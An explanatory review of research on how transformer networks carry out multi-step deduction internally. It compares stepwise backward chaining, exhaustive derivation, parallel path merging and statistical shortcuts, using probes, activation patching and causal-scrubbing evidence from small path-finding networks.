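# Do transformers deduce step by step, derive everything in parallel, or use shortcuts?

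## The deduction task and the ways a transformer could solve it

Deductive reasoning draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face this task whenever a user supplies facts and rules and asks what follows. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of similar processing layers. A transformer can answer a deductive question correctly without writing out any steps, and one cannot tell from the answer alone how the network reached it. It may have applied the rules one after another. It may have worked out everything that follows from the facts, whether or not the question needed it, or joined short stretches of the argument into longer ones. Or it may have relied on a surface feature of the question, such as the number of rules, that tended to go with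 the right answer in its training data.

Early work measured accuracy. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers on computer-generated puzzles in simple English and reported 99% accuracy, with scores of 95% or more on questions that needed longer chains of rules than any in training. They claimed only that the networks reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the networks were "reasoning". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained a network that scored almost perfectly but failed on differently sampled puzzles of the same kind. They concluded that it had learned statistical regularities rather than deduction. Since high accuracy is compatible with either explanation, later researchers studied the networks' internal states.

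### Facts, rules and proofs

A *fact* is a statement the prompt gives as true. A *rule* has the form "if A and B, then C", with one or more premises and exactly one conclusion. Logicians call such rules Horn rules, or definite clauses. Zhang and colleagues define a statement as provable if it is a fact, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable. In these puzzles, any statement that is not provable counts as false.

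The task uses only Horn rules, so a conventional program can settle any question in time proportional to the size of the problem. Reasoning in full propositional logic, by contrast, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The task is difficult for a transformer because it must reach the answer within a fixed number of layers.

A *proof tree* shows how the necessary facts and rules combine to support a conclusion. In one of Clark and colleagues' puzzles, Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and rough people are green. The proof that Bob is green runs from "big" through "rough" to "green". The puzzle also has a rule that anyone round and big is blue, so "Bob is blue" follows too, but it isn't needed to prove that Bob is green. Such a statement is an *off-path fact*. The *derivable set* contains the given facts and everything that follows from them. Clark and colleagues'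 puzzle generator computes this whole set to choose its questions and labels. The network receives only the label "true" or "false" for each question, so its training signal doesn't require it to compute the whole set.

A small abstract example makes the competing procedures easier to compare. The letters stand for statements, and an arrow for a rule with one premise:

- Fact: A
- Rules: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, A→F, F→G, H→I
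- Question: does E follow?

E follows from A by the four rules that lead from A to E. The derivable statements are A, B, C, D, E, F and G. F and G are off-path facts, while H and I are not derivable because nothing supplies H. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) defines the depth of a statement as the round in which it first appears if one applies every usable rule in each round. B and F have depth 1, C and G depth 2, D depth 3 and E depth 4.

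### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. This list is the token's running state, or *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, the state of token *i* after layer ℓ is

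x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. *Attention* is the part that moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weight for every other token, according to how well the two states match, and adds a mixture of information from the highly weighted ones. In the example, the token B in the rule B→C could match the token B in A→B, and so pick up the information that A leads to B.

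A transformer layer processes all tokens at the same time, and each token's update uses the other tokens' states from the previous layer. A layer can therefore carry out many steps at once, as long as none of them needs the result of another. A step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer. Most of the argument about how transformers deduce is over which steps of a proof depend on each other in this way.

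One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*. It ends with a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and it yields one output token. A model that writes out its reasoning, called *chain of thought*, performs a new forward pass for each token and can use its earlier text as notes. The internal computation still matters. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that to avoid a wrong turn, a model must, in the worst case, search ahead within a single pass before it writes the next step.

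A *mask* determines which tokens can pass information to which. Under a causal mask, a token receives information only from the tokens before it. GPT-style models and Brinkmann and colleagues' network use causal masks. Under a bidirectional mask, every token of the problem can receive information from every other. The BERT and RoBERTa models that Zhang and colleagues and Clark and colleagues trained use bidirectional masks. Saparov and colleagues also dropped the causal mask because their prompts list the rules in random order.

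Suppose the prompt lists D→E before any rule that leads to D. Under a causal mask, the tokens of D→E cannot receive the information that D follows, so the step to E has to happen at a later token. Vompa and Tammet trained otherwise identical networks with and without the two-way mask, and found that the two-way mask raised accuracy on answers without written steps by about 8 percentage points, plus or minus 7, on one test set. If the question comes at the end of the prompt, a causal mask also prevents the states at the facts and rules from depending on it, so anything the network computes there is the same whichever question follows. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, report such a computation in a small model trained on arithmetic word problems, whose internal states recorded which quantities depend on which before any question had appeared.

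### Probes and activation patching

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property of the input from a network's internal states. Brinkmann and colleagues, whose network finds paths through tree diagrams, used linear probes, the simplest type, to test whether the first layer joins the two ends of each link in the tree. They trained a probe to predict the whole link from the state at the token for its end point. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. A probe at the starting point of each link reached only 0.19 after the same layer, because the causal mask keeps information about the end point from reaching earlier tokens. In the worked example, a probe that could read "F is true" from the network's states would be evidence that the network derives more than the question needs. A high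 score shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network's output depends on a particular internal state. Researchers run the network on two inputs with different answers, for instance the worked example and a copy in which H→C replaces B→C, so that E no longer follows. They store the internal states from the original run, then run the altered prompt with one stored state swapped in. If the answer moves back towards "yes", that state carried information the answer depends on. Brinkmann and colleagues measure the shift by the difference in logits, LD(r, r′) = Logit(r) − Logit(r′), where r is the answer to the original input and r′ the answer to the altered one. An effect shows that a state matters at that point in the computation, but not what the state represents. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, since the network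 may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

### Rule chains as paths in a graph

Much of the evidence on deduction comes from experiments on path-finding in a directed graph, which is a set of points (*vertices*) with arrows (*edges*) between them. The two problems are the same when every rule has a single premise. Each statement becomes a vertex, and each rule becomes an edge from its premise to its conclusion. A proof is then a path from a fact to the statement being asked about. If the prompt supplies a single fact, the derivable set is that fact plus its *reachable set*, meaning every vertex you can reach from it by following edges.

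Saparov and colleagues illustrate the match with statements about Alice. If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded and has fur. If she is a bird, she is warm-blooded. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver, and if she has fur, she sheds. The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. The network must produce the next statement in the proof, which is that Alice is warm-blooded. Edges lead from "mammal" to both "warm-blooded" and "has fur". Both branches continue for one more step, so the network must look two steps ahead to tell which one leads to "can shiver". Saparov and colleagues call this distance the *lookahead* and use it to measure difficulty. They also trained networks on such sentences instead of bare graphs, and training went much the same way.

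Deduction is no longer equivalent to finding a path in a graph when rules have several premises. Clark and colleagues' puzzle includes the rule that anyone young and round is kind, and it describes Alan as young but not round. An edge from "young" to "kind" would give Alan a path to "kind", yet he is not provably kind, because the path establishes only one of the two premises. A proof that uses such a rule branches into a separate proof of each premise, whereas a proof from single-premise rules is one unbranched chain. Results on graphs therefore apply directly to single-premise deduction, but extending them to general deduction requires an additional argument. Rules with several premises are also harder for some of the procedures below.

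### Four procedures on one example

*Backward chaining* starts from the question. To establish E, it finds the rule that concludes E and takes that rule's premise, D, as its new goal. From D it moves to C, then to B, then to A, which is a fact. It never visits F or G, which are off this path. Each move depends on the one before, so a network that makes one move per layer needs four layers, plus any it uses to read the rules. Brinkmann and colleagues found this procedure in their six-layer network. Its first layer joins the ends of each edge, and each remaining layer can climb one level, so L layers allow L − 1 steps. Backward chaining is easy in the worked example because only one rule concludes each statement. When several rules conclude the same statement, it can run into dead ends. In the puzzle about Alice, two rules conclude "warm-blooded", so a backward search has to consider "bird"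 as well as "mammal".

Forward chaining starts from the facts, so a network that follows a single chain must immediately choose between A→B and A→F. If it takes A→F, it gets stuck at G. *Exhaustive derivation* avoids the choice by applying every usable rule in every round. It derives B and F in the first round, C and G in the second, D in the third and E in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand so that each layer performs one round. With n layers, the model solves every problem of up to n − 2 steps, and a twelve-layer version answered all problems up to depth 10 correctly. This proves that suitable weights exist, but is no evidence that training finds them.

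*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) also describes a search that combines the two directions, running forwards from what is known and backwards from the goal until they meet. If each step offers b choices and the shortest proof has D steps, searching in one direction takes time of order b^D, while searching from both ends takes about 2b^(D/2). For a ten-step proof with three choices per step, these come to 59,049 and 486.

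*Path merging* treats each rule as a known path of one edge, and at each layer joins all paths that meet end to end. The seven rules of the example provide seven such paths. The first merge adds A⇒C, B⇒D, C⇒E and A⇒G, where the double arrow means "leads to, by one or more rules", so the network now holds every path of up to two edges. A second merge joins A⇒C to C⇒E and yields A⇒E, which together with the fact A answers the question. It also adds A⇒D and B⇒E, and the network still holds H⇒I. B⇒E is not needed for the answer, and neither H nor I is true. Path merging records which statements would lead to which, but does not mark any statement as true. As Vompa and Tammet note, compressing A→B and B→C into A→C leaves B unproved. This gives researchers a possible way to tell merging from exhaustive derivation, because a network that only applies rules to known facts does not need to connect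 H with I.

*Shortcuts* predict the answer without chaining rules. Extra rules never undo a proof, so a statement is more likely to be derivable when the prompt contains more rules. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples of puzzles, the answer was "true" well over half the time once a puzzle had more than 40 rules. A network that has learned this regularity can beat random guessing without using the content of any rule. If H→D replaces C→D in the worked example, there are still one fact and seven rules, and E still appears once among the rules, but E no longer follows. A procedure that uses only these counts gives both versions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

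The procedures also differ on questions with a negative answer. To check whether I follows, backward chaining traces I back to H, finds no fact or rule that supplies H, and stops after one step. Exhaustive derivation can conclude that I does not follow only after four rounds, when its set of derivable statements is complete. A true statement has the same proof depth in both directions, but Vompa and Tammet observe that the amount of work for a false one depends on the algorithm. Puzzles balanced for one direction can therefore be unbalanced for the other, and this imbalance is a source of shortcuts.

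### Two meanings of "parallel"

Researchers call several of these procedures parallel, but they do not always mean the same thing. One meaning is that the network derives many facts in the same layer. Exhaustive derivation is parallel in this sense because it obtains B and F together. It would need no extra layers to apply a hundred more rules that start from A, but it still advances along each chain one step at a time, so one more link between A and E would require another layer.

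In the other sense of "parallel", the network covers several steps of a single chain in one layer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, use "parallel reasoning" in this sense and contrast it with "linear" reasoning, which covers one step per layer. They derive how far a chain can extend if every token may match and merge with earlier tokens in each layer. Under a causal mask, L attention layers can cover at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps, and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 if the prompt lists the links in a favourable order. By these bounds, the four links of the worked example need three or four layers, only slightly fewer than backward chaining needs. A chain of thirty links needs at most six layers, whereas a network that spends one layer reading the rules and then covers one link per layer needs thirty-one.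 Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, reach a similar conclusion for networks that write out a search step by step and look ahead before each step. For k layers, with k at least 3, they construct a network that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) edges. Both results concern what a transformer can represent. Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer network that reached their predicted maximum, but Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training succeeds covers only two-layer networks, which don't use the doubling.

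Evidence for one kind of parallelism is not evidence for the other. A probe that finds F among the network's internal states supports breadth, but the network may still follow only one link per layer. A network that proves E in fewer layers than there are links must have merged steps or used a shortcut, and may never have derived F. In path merging, as Saparov and colleagues describe it, every vertex extends its reachable set in every layer and the sets can double in size, so it is parallel in both senses. Brinkmann and colleagues' network falls in between. For long paths, it runs several backward chains from different tokens at the same time, each at one step per layer, and merges them towards the end.

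The procedures lead to different expectations about a network's behaviour and its internal states:

| Procedure | Layers for a proof of n links | Off-path facts | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining, one link per layer | About n, plus one or two for reading the rules | None, though it may visit unprovable premises | Correct for any mix of puzzles until the proof outgrows the layers |
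| Exhaustive derivation | About n, plus one or two | All of them: F and G as well as B to E | Correct until the proof outgrows the layers; several premises per rule pose no special problem |
| Path merging | About log₂ n, plus a few | Links to them (A⇒F, A⇒G), and links between unproved statements (H⇒I) | Correct for chains far longer than the number of layers; rules with several premises cause trouble |
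| Shortcut | The same few layers for any n | None, and no intermediate facts either | Accuracy drops when the counts no longer go with the answer, even for short proofs |

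## Stepwise chaining: one inference per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a transformer can deduce one step at a time. They worked out what each layer of a small path-finding network contributes to the answer, then tested their account by replacing parts of the computation and checking whether the network's predictions changed as expected. The account holds up well for goals up to five steps away. When the goal is farther away, the network also runs chains from other starting points in parallel and uses partial guesses.

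### The task

Each example is a binary tree with 16 nodes. Every node except the *root*, at the top, has exactly one parent, and no node has more than two children. The goal is always a *leaf*, a node without children. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, then the goal and the root. The network writes the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. In terms of deduction, the root is the given fact and the goal is the statement to prove.

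The task is difficult because the network has to write the path from the root down to the goal, so it must look ahead to choose between the root's two children. Writing the path from the goal up would need only one look-up per output token, since each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a single-layer construction for this reversed task, which at each step attends to the parent of the node it has just written.

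Brinkmann and colleagues' network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. A *head* is an attention unit with its own rule for matching tokens, and larger models have many per layer. The researchers trained the network on 150,000 trees with the edges shuffled, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole path was right. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. By their formula there are about 2 × 10^20 labelled trees of this size, so the network cannot have memorised them, but it could still have learned a shortcut.

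### How the network climbs the tree

In one of the paper's example trees, the path from the root to the goal is 10→3→1→15→9. Node 10 has a second child, 14, which doesn't lead to the goal. To write its first output, the network has to choose 3 over 14.

The first layer joins the two ends of each edge, so the token for 9 in the edge 15→9 then holds both 15 and 9. Brinkmann and colleagues multiplied out the head's matching weights and found that at each end point the head attends to the token just before it. At every token after the goal, it attends to the goal. A probe for the goal at the tokens where the network writes its path had an F1 score of 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

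The later layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call *deduction heads*. A deduction head finds the edge that ends at the node the last token has reached and copies the edge's starting node to the last token, moving one level up the tree. It works like an *induction head*, a well-known copying mechanism in language models, in reverse. If A B has appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. A deduction head instead goes from a second B to A. It can do so only because the first layer has already placed both ends of the edge at one token, where the head can match one end and copy the other.

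In the example, the head in each layer does the following at the last token of the prompt:

| Layer | What the head looks up | Node it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal named in the prompt | 9 |
| 2 | The edge that ends at 9 | 15 |
| 3 | The edge that ends at 15 | 1 |
| 4 | The edge that ends at 1 | 3 |
| 5 | The edge that ends at 3 | 10 |
| 6 | No edge, since the chain has reached the root | None |

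After the fifth layer, the chain has reached the current position, node 10. The next step on the path is node 3, which was added to the chain just before node 10. Brinkmann and colleagues report that when the root is four steps from the goal, the sixth head stops acting as a deduction head, so some part of the network must detect that the chain has arrived, but they don't isolate that part. After the network outputs 3, the next forward pass starts from there and needs a chain one link shorter.

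By this point the last token's state contains five nodes at once, and each head has to look up the most recent one without confusing it with the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, explain how this can work. Their networks answer questions of the form "which item lies two steps on from A?". The first layer joins the two tokens of each pair, and each later layer takes one step. Each layer writes its result through its own matrix, which acts as a separate storage slot (a "buffer"), and the next layer's matching weights read from that slot. The condition for a correct match in layer *l* is

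W_vo(l−1) · W_qk(l) · W_vo(0)ᵀ ≈ I

where W_vo(l−1) is the matrix through which the previous layer wrote the latest result, W_vo(0) is the one through which the first layer joined the pairs, W_qk(l) is the matching rule of layer *l*, and I is the identity matrix. If the product is close to the identity, each item matches itself and nothing else, even if the item never appeared in training.

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer, one-head network on two-step questions. It answered every test question that used familiar items, and over 82% of those that contained an item it had never seen. The match to the identity improved during training as accuracy did. They also set the weights of an eight-layer network by hand, using random matrices for the slots. It carried out seven steps, one fewer than its layers, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' account. Brinkmann and colleagues' chains run backwards,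 while Wang and colleagues' run forwards from the starting item, so a transformer can chain stepwise in either direction.

### Testing the account by intervention

Brinkmann and colleagues could analyze the weights directly only through the second layer, because the feed-forward networks between the heads make this intractable in later layers. For those layers they used *causal scrubbing*, a stricter relative of activation patching. The researcher hypothesizes what a component's output represents, then replaces that output with one from a different input for which the represented information is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the network's predictions should not get worse.

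Their hypothesis was that the head in layer *l* writes the node that is *l* − 1 edges above the goal. To test the head in layer 4, for instance, they took two trees that have the same node three edges above the goal but otherwise differ. They ran the network on one tree with the layer-4 output from the other, and measured how much of its performance survived:

share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

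Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, for the altered network, for a network that treats every output as equally likely, and for the intact network. A share of 100% means the swap did no harm, 0% means the altered network did no better than uniform guessing, and a negative share means it did worse.

For paths of up to five edges, the swaps recovered close to 100% of the performance. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly fitted the hypothesis, but the heads in the last two did not. After swaps in those last two layers, the network confidently made wrong predictions, and the scale on the researchers' plot extends down to −200%.

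Passing this test is not conclusive on its own, because a head whose output made no difference would pass too. When the goal is two edges away, the sixth layer has nothing left to compute, so swapping its output should be harmless on almost any theory. The hypothesis is supported by different kinds of evidence that agree. The attention patterns show each head looking up the next edge in the chain, and the test fails on paths too long for a chain that advances one edge per layer.

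Brinkmann and colleagues also visualized what the network would predict if it stopped at each depth. They removed the later layers and trained a linear map to predict the next node from the state at that point. They then drew the predictions onto example trees with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges. These pictures make the procedure easier to follow, but they cover only four trees.

### When the goal is more than five steps away

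A single chain can cover at most L − 1 edges, which is five in this network. Many of the trees have longer paths, and the network solves those too.

The network does so partly by running more chains from other tokens. Many tokens in the prompt are no longer needed after the first layer, because commas contain no information about the tree and the starting point of each edge has already been copied to the next token. The network reuses some of these tokens, which Brinkmann and colleagues call *register tokens*. In the first layer, a register token attends to some node in the tree, and in the following layers it climbs from that node as the last token climbs from the goal. In the last two layers, the last token attends to the register tokens and joins their partial paths to its own. If the last token has traced the goal G back through C to B, and a register token has traced B back through E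 to A, the shared node B lets the network connect A to G.

The choice of starting node doesn't depend on the question, because the goal appears in the prompt only after the register tokens. In a sample of 1,000 trees, each register position usually started from the same node label. Position 36, for example, mostly started from node 6. It started from another node when node 6 had not yet appeared in the prompt, and so was hidden by the causal mask, or when node 6 was a leaf, which is never the starting point of an edge. Brinkmann and colleagues traced this pattern to the weights, where the code for each position matches the code for particular nodes.

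To check that the register tokens hold partial paths, they trained a probe on 8,000 examples to read the expected path from each token's state after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 0.93. They had inferred the expected paths from the attention patterns, so this result shows that the patterns and the states agree. To learn whether the network uses the paths, they patched the register tokens after layer 4 with states from other trees, in ten runs of 1,000 examples each. They did this at nodes with more than one child, where the network has to choose. The patch had no effect on the output scores when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a strong effect beyond that.

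That result separates the two mechanisms quite cleanly. The partial paths are present within the main chain's reach, but they affect the answer only beyond it. Even there, the answer depends on them only partly, because the network also has a cruder method.

The heads in layers 5 and 6 apply a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Probes for the current node's children, and for which of them are leaves, scored 0.00 after layer 4, about 0.5 after layer 5, and 0.98 and 0.96 after layer 6. The two heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the output score of its end point and raises the score of its starting point. The scores of nodes already on the path are also lowered. The two effects of the edges roughly cancel for most nodes inside the tree, but leaves, which start no edges, only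 have their scores lowered. The score of a child of the current node is not lowered, because the heads skip the edge that leads to it, and it rises if the child has children. In the example tree, node 7 has the children 5 and 6, and only 6 has a child of its own. If the current node is 7 and the goal is distant, the network would therefore favour 6.

The heuristic is partly sound, because a leaf that isn't the goal cannot lie on the path and should be avoided. But if both children have children, it gives no valid reason to prefer either. It works best on long paths, because a tree with only 16 nodes has little room for branches beside them. A path of 13 edges passes through 14 of the nodes, and the other two can create at most two forks. Avoiding leaves resolves these forks unless the two nodes form a side branch of their own. High accuracy on the longest paths is therefore weak evidence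 that the network followed them step by step.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing with these additions, leaving unchanged whatever the last two heads read from the register tokens and the end points of edges. The model kept most of its performance at every path length. The extended account fits the whole range, but it is also easier to satisfy than the original because the test swaps less of the computation.

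### How far the label "backward chaining" fits

The label implies that inference runs from conclusions to premises, starting from the question. Every chain in this network runs in that direction, including those at the register tokens, but only the chain at the last token starts from the question. The others start from nodes that depend mainly on a token's position in the prompt, and they record what leads to those nodes whether or not the answer needs it. A logic program that chains backwards would not do this extra work.

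The network also starts from only a handful of nodes, not from every node as in path merging, so it does not derive everything. It joins the results only at the end. "Backward chaining" accurately describes how the network handles goals within five steps. For longer paths, its method is more fully described as several backward chains run in parallel and joined late, with a heuristic for the cases they miss.

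Brinkmann and colleagues similarly suggest that transformers may have a built-in tendency towards highly parallel strategies in search and reasoning, because extra tokens can make up for missing layers. This is surprising, since their paper provides the best case for sequential inference.

Wang and colleagues found a comparable switch when they gave a four-layer network questions that needed four steps, one more than it could take at one step per layer. Instead of chaining stepwise, the network carried out steps at several tokens at once in its second layer and combined them in the later layers. In both sets of experiments, the networks chained stepwise when they had enough layers and worked in parallel otherwise.

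### Limits of the evidence

The detailed account comes from one small network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which slight changes to the training settings or starting weights produced quite different algorithms for the same task. The network also has only one attention head per layer, so the last token can perform only one look-up in each layer, which may have encouraged a tidy procedure. They leave open whether large language models trained on ordinary text use similar mechanisms.

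The prompt format also helped by using one token for a node when it starts an edge and a different token when it ends one, so a deduction head can search for end points without confusing them with starting points. In ordinary language, "mammal" is the same word on either side of a rule. Training used shuffled edges, but the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

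These results are hard to generalise to all deduction mainly because every problem is a tree. Each node in a tree has one parent, so each look-up has one correct result. If two rules led to the same conclusion, a deduction head that found both would split its attention between them and copy a mixture of their premises, and the next layer would have to search for two nodes at once. These experiments don't show whether a network could learn to do that. Every node in the tree also follows from the root, so the network has to choose which way to go but never has to decide whether the goal follows at all, or recognise a chain that ends without reaching a fact.

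The limit of L − 1 steps is the most that a single chain can cover, but a network with L layers won't necessarily learn to chain that far. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained an eight-layer, one-head network on graphs in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. Given the end of one branch, the network had to name the branch's first node. They trained a separate copy of the network for each branch length. Chaining at one step per layer would allow up to seven steps, but the network learned the task only when the branches were three edges long. With four edges it did no better than guessing among the first nodes. Networks with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four edges.

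In the networks that trained successfully, attention patterns suggested the same strategy that Brinkmann and colleagues found. In graphs with three or more branches, the last token's attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre and moved along them in backward order. In the networks that failed, attention spread almost evenly over all the branches. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the network, so this is weaker evidence than causal scrubbing provides.

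Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training signal. Training only on four-step problems doesn't reward a network for a chain that works for one or two steps, so the network can't build up to longer chains gradually. They contrast this with the training of Saparov and colleagues, which mixed near and far goals and produced much deeper search. Brinkmann and colleagues' trees also contained goals at many distances, which may be why their network learned to use all of its layers. A follow-up experiment by Xu and colleagues also supports this explanation. They first taught the eight-layer network to write out the backward steps, then gradually removed the written steps during training. The network then perfectly solved two-branch graphs with six edges per branch, twice the length it had learned from answers alone.

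## Path merging: every vertex collects what it can reach

Saparov and colleagues found this deeper search in a network with six layers, the same number as Brinkmann and colleagues' network. At one inference per layer it could look about five steps ahead, but it solves problems that need up to 20 steps and is right at least 96% of the time at every distance. Saparov and colleagues explain this by path merging, in which every layer extends the set of vertices reachable from each vertex. Their work is the strongest case so far that a trained transformer searches in parallel, although one of its main tests is easier to pass than it looks.

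### The task and its difficulty

Each prompt lists the edges of a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same vertex, in random order. The prompt then names a start vertex and a goal, and the network outputs one token, the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. Unlike the nodes in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, a vertex can have several parents, so a search must handle routes that join as well as split. If several paths lead to the goal, Saparov and colleagues take the training label from one chosen at random, but accept a step along any of them in testing. A path to the goal always exists, so the network never has to decide whether a conclusion follows.

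Their exact definition of the lookahead is:

L = min(|P|, max_i |S_i|)

Here P is the path from the start to the goal, and the S_i are the other paths that leave the start and share no later vertex with P. The formula takes the smaller number because a search can find the right branch either by following P to the goal or by following every other branch to its end and choosing the one that remains. If the goal is 15 edges away but the only other branch stops after two, the lookahead is 2. In the puzzle about Alice, both branches are two edges long, so the lookahead is also 2.

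### Three training distributions

Random graphs rarely require much lookahead. Saparov and colleagues built their *naive distribution* by putting the vertices in order and giving each new one between one and four parents from the earlier ones. Most of the resulting problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur.

In the *star distribution*, several chains of equal length lead away from a central start vertex, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

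The *balanced distribution* makes every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common. For a lookahead of L, the generator draws a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then adds other branches of L or L + 1 edges. At this point the start is easy to identify because it has no incoming edge and every other vertex has exactly one. So the generator also adds a chain leading into the start, and extra vertices linked randomly to the rest of the graph in a way that gives a few vertices many edges.

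The researchers trained a separate copy of the same network on each distribution. The network has one attention head per layer and no causal mask, and its prompts hold up to 41 vertices. Each copy was trained on 883 million examples, generated afresh during training so that it could not memorise them. The researchers also trained a fourth copy on balanced graphs with lookaheads of 12 or less.

The copy trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new naive graphs, but on balanced graphs its accuracy fell from 93% at a lookahead of 4 to 26% at 5. Few of its training examples were that deep. Testing only on naive graphs would not have revealed this failure. The copy trained on star graphs scored at least 92% on balanced graphs of any lookahead, but only 65% on naive ones. The copy trained on balanced graphs scored 99% on naive graphs and 100% on star graphs. A shortcut that depended on a quirk of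 the balanced generator would probably not have worked so well on the other two types.

Saparov and colleagues also wrote the task in sentences, using rules such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", with each word and punctuation mark as a token. The invented nouns prevent the network from using knowledge about real categories. The largest problems had 30 vertices. As with bare graphs, larger problems were harder to learn, and the difference was greater when the researchers measured the computation needed instead of the number of examples. They did not examine the internal states of the networks trained on sentences, so their evidence about the algorithm comes only from bare graphs.

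### Eight edges in four layers

Saparov and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a path of eight edges, from vertex 1 through vertices 2, 3 and so on to vertex 9. Before the first layer, the state at each vertex contains only that vertex. In each layer, attention looks for a vertex at the edge of the current vertex's set, meaning the farthest one it has reached so far, and copies in the set stored there. At vertex 1 this proceeds as follows:

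| Layer | Vertex 1 copies from | Set stored there | Vertex 1's set afterwards | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertex 2 | {2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 2 | Vertex 2 | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | 2 |
| 3 | Vertex 3 | {3, 4, 5} | {1, …, 5} | 4 |
| 4 | Vertex 5 | {5, …, 9} | {1, …, 9} | 8 |

The reach can double with each layer because every vertex builds its own set at the same time. Vertex 5 can supply four new vertices in the fourth layer only because it built its own set in the first three. After ℓ layers a set covers up to 2^(ℓ−1) edges, so four layers can cover eight edges. A single backward chain of the kind Brinkmann and colleagues found would need nine layers to cover the same distance. Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built network doubles its reach in a similar way, after a layer that gathers each vertex's neighbours.

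The head can find the right vertex by looking for a token whose set overlaps with the current one, or by using position, since the two ends of an edge are next to each other in the prompt. The sets can also run the other way, so that each vertex stores the vertices that lead to it. In deduction, a statement would then store every statement that would be enough to prove it. Joining routes cause no difficulty in either direction, because two routes to the same vertex add the same members to the set.

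### Rebuilding the computation from one input

To test whether trained networks do this, Saparov and colleagues developed a way to recover a *computation graph* from the network's behaviour on one input. The graph records which token passed information to which, in which layer, and why. They build it in five steps:

1. They run the network on the input and record its states, its attention weights and its output scores.
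2. In the last layer, they take each weight by which the final token draws on another token and set it to zero. They then try the opposite, and raise it to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's chosen answer by more than a threshold, they mark the operation as important. They need both changes because in some layers a token attends strongly to every token except one, and the exception carries the information.
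3. They make the same two changes to every weight in the earlier layers. They mark a weight if changing it lowers the score of the answer, or noticeably shifts one of the last-layer weights from step 2.
4. They work out what each marked operation depends on. The researchers replace one vertex label with a label that does not occur in the prompt, or blank out the code for one position, and recompute how well the two tokens match while holding the earlier attention weights fixed. If changing the label of vertex 5 alters the match, one of the two states contains vertex 5 and the head is using it.
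5. They assemble the graph from the first layer upwards. Each token begins with only its own label and position. An operation is *explainable* if the two tokens already contain, by this bookkeeping, every feature the operation depends on, and the receiving token then gains those features. At the end they remove every operation that has no chain of explainable operations leading to the output.

This is a stricter test than reading attention patterns, because an operation has to affect the answer and has to use information that earlier layers could have put there. It also takes a lot of compute, so the researchers could apply it only to their smaller networks. A six-layer network with 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights, and the number of forward passes per input grows with that number times the number of features the researchers alter.

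The method's five steps don't need a candidate algorithm in advance, which Saparov and colleagues present as an advantage. However, they did need one to score the results.

### What the reconstruction found

They applied the method to 2,000 inputs: 100 naive graphs and 100 balanced graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19. They then classified the operations in each graph as merges of two sets or copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. An input counted as "explained" by path merging if, for every vertex on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex from its token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer.

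By this standard, path merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs, depending on the lookahead, for the network trained on all balanced graphs. In an untrained network used as a control, it explained 5% of inputs on naive graphs and at a lookahead of 1, and none at larger lookaheads, so such chains rarely arise without training.

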